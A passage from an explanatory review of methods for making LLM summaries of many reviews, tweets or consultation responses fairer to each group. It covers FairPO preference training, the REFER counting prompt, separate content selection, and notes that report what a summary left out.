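Training can also target the representation of groups. FairPO, a method by Li and colleagues, uses preference training, which shows a model pairs of outputs and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. It creates the pairs as follows:

1. The model summarizes a set of reviews or tweets, and software finds which group the summary covers best and which it covers least.
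2. The software removes a tenth of the texts, taken from the best-covered group in one version and from the least-covered group in another. The model summarizes each version.
3. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the better example and the one with the worst score becomes the worse example.

Equal Coverage measures fairness within one summary, so Li and colleagues added weights to correct biases that recur across many summaries. For the better summary in a pair, the weight for each group is:

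w = 2 ÷ [1 + (O ÷ U)^(C ÷ τ)]

O and U measure how far recent summaries have over- and underrepresented the group, C measures how far this summary favours it, and τ is a constant. When C ÷ τ is 1, the weight is 1.33 if the group's underrepresentation has been twice its overrepresentation, and 0.67 if the reverse is true. The model therefore learns more from summaries that offset the bias in recent ones.

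Li and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 sets each of Amazon reviews, tweets by political leaning and tweets by stance. All the summaries were about 50 words long. The table shows averages over the three collections, multiplied by 100, with lower values meaning fairer summaries.

| Model | Equal Coverage, before and after | Coverage Parity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14, 4.53 | 1.30, 0.50 |
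| Mistral 7B | 5.12, 4.04 | 1.57, 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11, 4.15 | 1.35, 0.46 |

Coverage Parity fell by 62 to 73 percent, but Equal Coverage fell by only 12 to 21 percent. The models became much less likely to favour the same group repeatedly, while individual summaries remained almost as uneven as before. This would help a company that summarizes thousands of products more than a council that needs one summary. The weights contributed to the drop in Coverage Parity, which was 0.25 to 0.28 higher in a version without them.

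The scores may overstate how well FairPO works, because Li and colleagues used Equal Coverage both to select the training examples and to score the results. They therefore asked people to compare FairPO's summaries with those of ordinary preference training. People judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and the other summary fairer in 9. Li and colleagues report a significant difference, but if the two methods were equally fair, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

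FairPO did not noticeably reduce summary quality, according to an LLM judge. A prompt describing the mix of groups also improved fairness, but it made the summaries worse, especially for Gemma 2. FairPO needs only one graphics processor, but it requires labelled training texts and access to the model's parameters, which rules out many commercial models. Li and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of text, so a model trained on reviews may be no fairer with consultation responses.

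### Asking the model to count first

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, tested a prompt that asks the model to work out how many of the texts are, for example, positive and negative, and then to write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. The method works with any model because it changes only the prompt. People often reason better about frequencies, such as 30 out of 100, than about abstract probabilities, and the researchers expected the same of language models.

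They tested five models on sets of 30 political tweets or 8 product reviews, with the two sides split evenly or 75 to 25. Without the counting step, 55 to 59 percent of the summaries underrepresented at least one side. The table shows how many percentage points that figure changed when they added the counting step to three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
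|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | +1.2 | −1.4 | +1.3 | +5.0 | +1.5 |
| "Be fair with your output" | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| "You are an unbiased person" | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −3.7 |

Counting alone made four of the five models less fair. Counting helped when the prompt also asked for fairness, but even the largest improvement left more than half of the summaries unfair by this test. Counting combined with an instruction to think step by step reduced GPT-4o-mini's figure by 3.7 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.8.

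The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worst. On a second measure, which compares the mix of statement types in each summary with the mix in the source, counting made the model less fair with all three prompts, by 3.1 to 5.9 points. This may be because a small model miscounts and then writes a summary to match the wrong numbers, but the fairness scores can't confirm this because they don't measure whether the count was right.

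The prompt also has to name the sides to count, so asking for a count of responses for and against the council's plan would not keep the model from omitting the hazard reports.

### Choosing the content before writing

When given a plain request for a summary, the model chooses the content and writes the text in one step. Another approach separates the two. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, for example, combines the beliefs expressed in the texts before a language model writes the summary. An official could check the combined list for missing hazards before the writing step. If the extraction step misses a view, however, the later steps can't recover it.

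Input can be selected for variety or for a representative mix, but the comparison by Thakur and colleagues suggests that varied input doesn't guarantee a varied summary. The model writing the summary can still omit a view that was in its input.

MODS, a system from 2025, gives each document its own speaker in a moderated exchange. This could reduce position bias, because a document that would have been in the middle of a long input gets its own turn. It could also help a minority whose views are in a separate document. But the summary can still omit what a speaker contributed, so it needs checking against the exchange.

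### Telling the reader what is missing

A summary of the council's 100 responses could come with a note that lists how many people held each view, which responses the summary did not use, and which main points it dropped.

A model should label each response separately and ordinary software should add up the labels, rather than the model counting a long list. On a passage-counting test in *Make Position Uninformative*, Qwen2.5-7B was right 8.5 percent of the time before the training described above and 0.5 percent afterwards. Larger and newer models may count better, but labeling separately is safer. Small groups still need a human check. If the labels are 95 percent accurate, about five of the 100 responses will be mislabeled, which is as many as reported the hazard.

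Software can list unused responses by matching each summary sentence to its sources with the attribution methods described earlier. These methods make mistakes, so the note may list a response that the summary did use. An unused response may also repeat a point that the summary took from someone else, in which case its author's view isn't missing. Listing the responses whose main point appears nowhere in the summary would be more useful.

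Dropped points are the hardest to list. For hospital records, the candidate omissions that OmitEHR finds could be a starting point. Clinicians reviewed whether those omissions were real, but did not judge whether seeing them would change a doctor's decision. For a consultation, researchers could give officials the same summary with and without a note listing the dropped points, then compare how many ask about a hazard the summary left out.

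A complete list of everything dropped could be nearly as long as the source, so someone has to choose which omissions the note should include. A note that lists three minor omissions but not the hazard could do more harm than no note at all, because it would suggest to officials that they didn't need to open the responses.
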